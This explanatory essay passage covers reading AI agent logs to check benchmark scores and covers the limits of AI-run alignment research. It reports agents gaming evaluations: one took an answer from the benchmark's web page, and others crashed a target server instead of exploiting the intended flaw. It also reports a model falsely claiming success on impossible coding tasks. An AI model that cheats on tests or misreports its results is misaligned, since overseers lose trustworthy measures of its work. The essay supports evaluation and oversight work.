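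Both experiments used models that are now old, and a story is a complete and reliable source, unlike many agent logs. More recently, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that existing debate methods may fail when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.

### The case for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators can't trust a benchmark score without examining how agents obtained it. Their examples show that log analysis can uncover scores that are too low as well as too high. Errors and ambiguities in a set of airline tasks had led evaluators to understate by nearly 50% how consistently leading agents succeed. On another benchmark, overly strict scoring rules lowered one model's result by 17%.

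They also answer the objection that log readers make mistakes. They say the methods are imperfect but extract information that a pass-or-fail result can't contain, and cost much less than running more evaluations. It also isn't necessary to read every log. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes an automated analysis of 2,184 runs out of 25,000. In one of those runs, an agent had found the answer on the benchmark's own web page.

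The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, reached a similar view after searching its old evaluation records with an AI tool. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports successes due to cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark and 4.8% of those from another. On the second benchmark, agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. These figures are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed cases. NIST (2025) encourages other evaluators to adopt such tools, but lists making them reliable as future work.

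The strongest argument for AI log readers is that people can check what they find. If an AI reader reports that an agent crashed the server at step 140, someone can look at step 140. A report that nothing is wrong takes more work to check. Log analysis is therefore much better at proving that a problem exists than at certifying that a run is clean, although a grader has to do both.

### When nobody can check the conclusion

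Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a task for which even a perfect log wouldn't be enough. Some researchers hope to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. This research would produce an estimate of the probability that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

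Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they must rely on indirect tests and judge how much those tests reveal. Such judgements have no clear marking scheme, and people may be systematically wrong about them. If developers train research agents on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

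Combining the results adds another risk, because the tests may share the same errors. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. If they all miss the same systems, the chance is still 20%. Agents built from the same model and trained on the same data are likely to share blind spots, and nobody may know how many. A reviewer could confirm every individual result and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

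The statistical corrections for partial evidence don't help here, because they require a sample of cases where someone knows the truth. A reviewer can use a log to confirm that an agent ran the experiments it reports, but not that the experiments measure the right thing.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a danger but don't estimate how likely it is. They accept that human research has the same weaknesses, and their claim that AI research would be worse rests mostly on reasoning, though they cite some evidence that the errors are already appearing. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks. A program can catch that kind of error. For research without a clear test of success, they see two possible remedies: training agents on tasks people can check and hoping the skill carries over, or breaking the research into parts people can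 judge. Either would have to work the first time. A shop that wrongly passes a refund will eventually hear from the customer or the bank, but developers who wrongly judge a system safe might find out only after releasing it.
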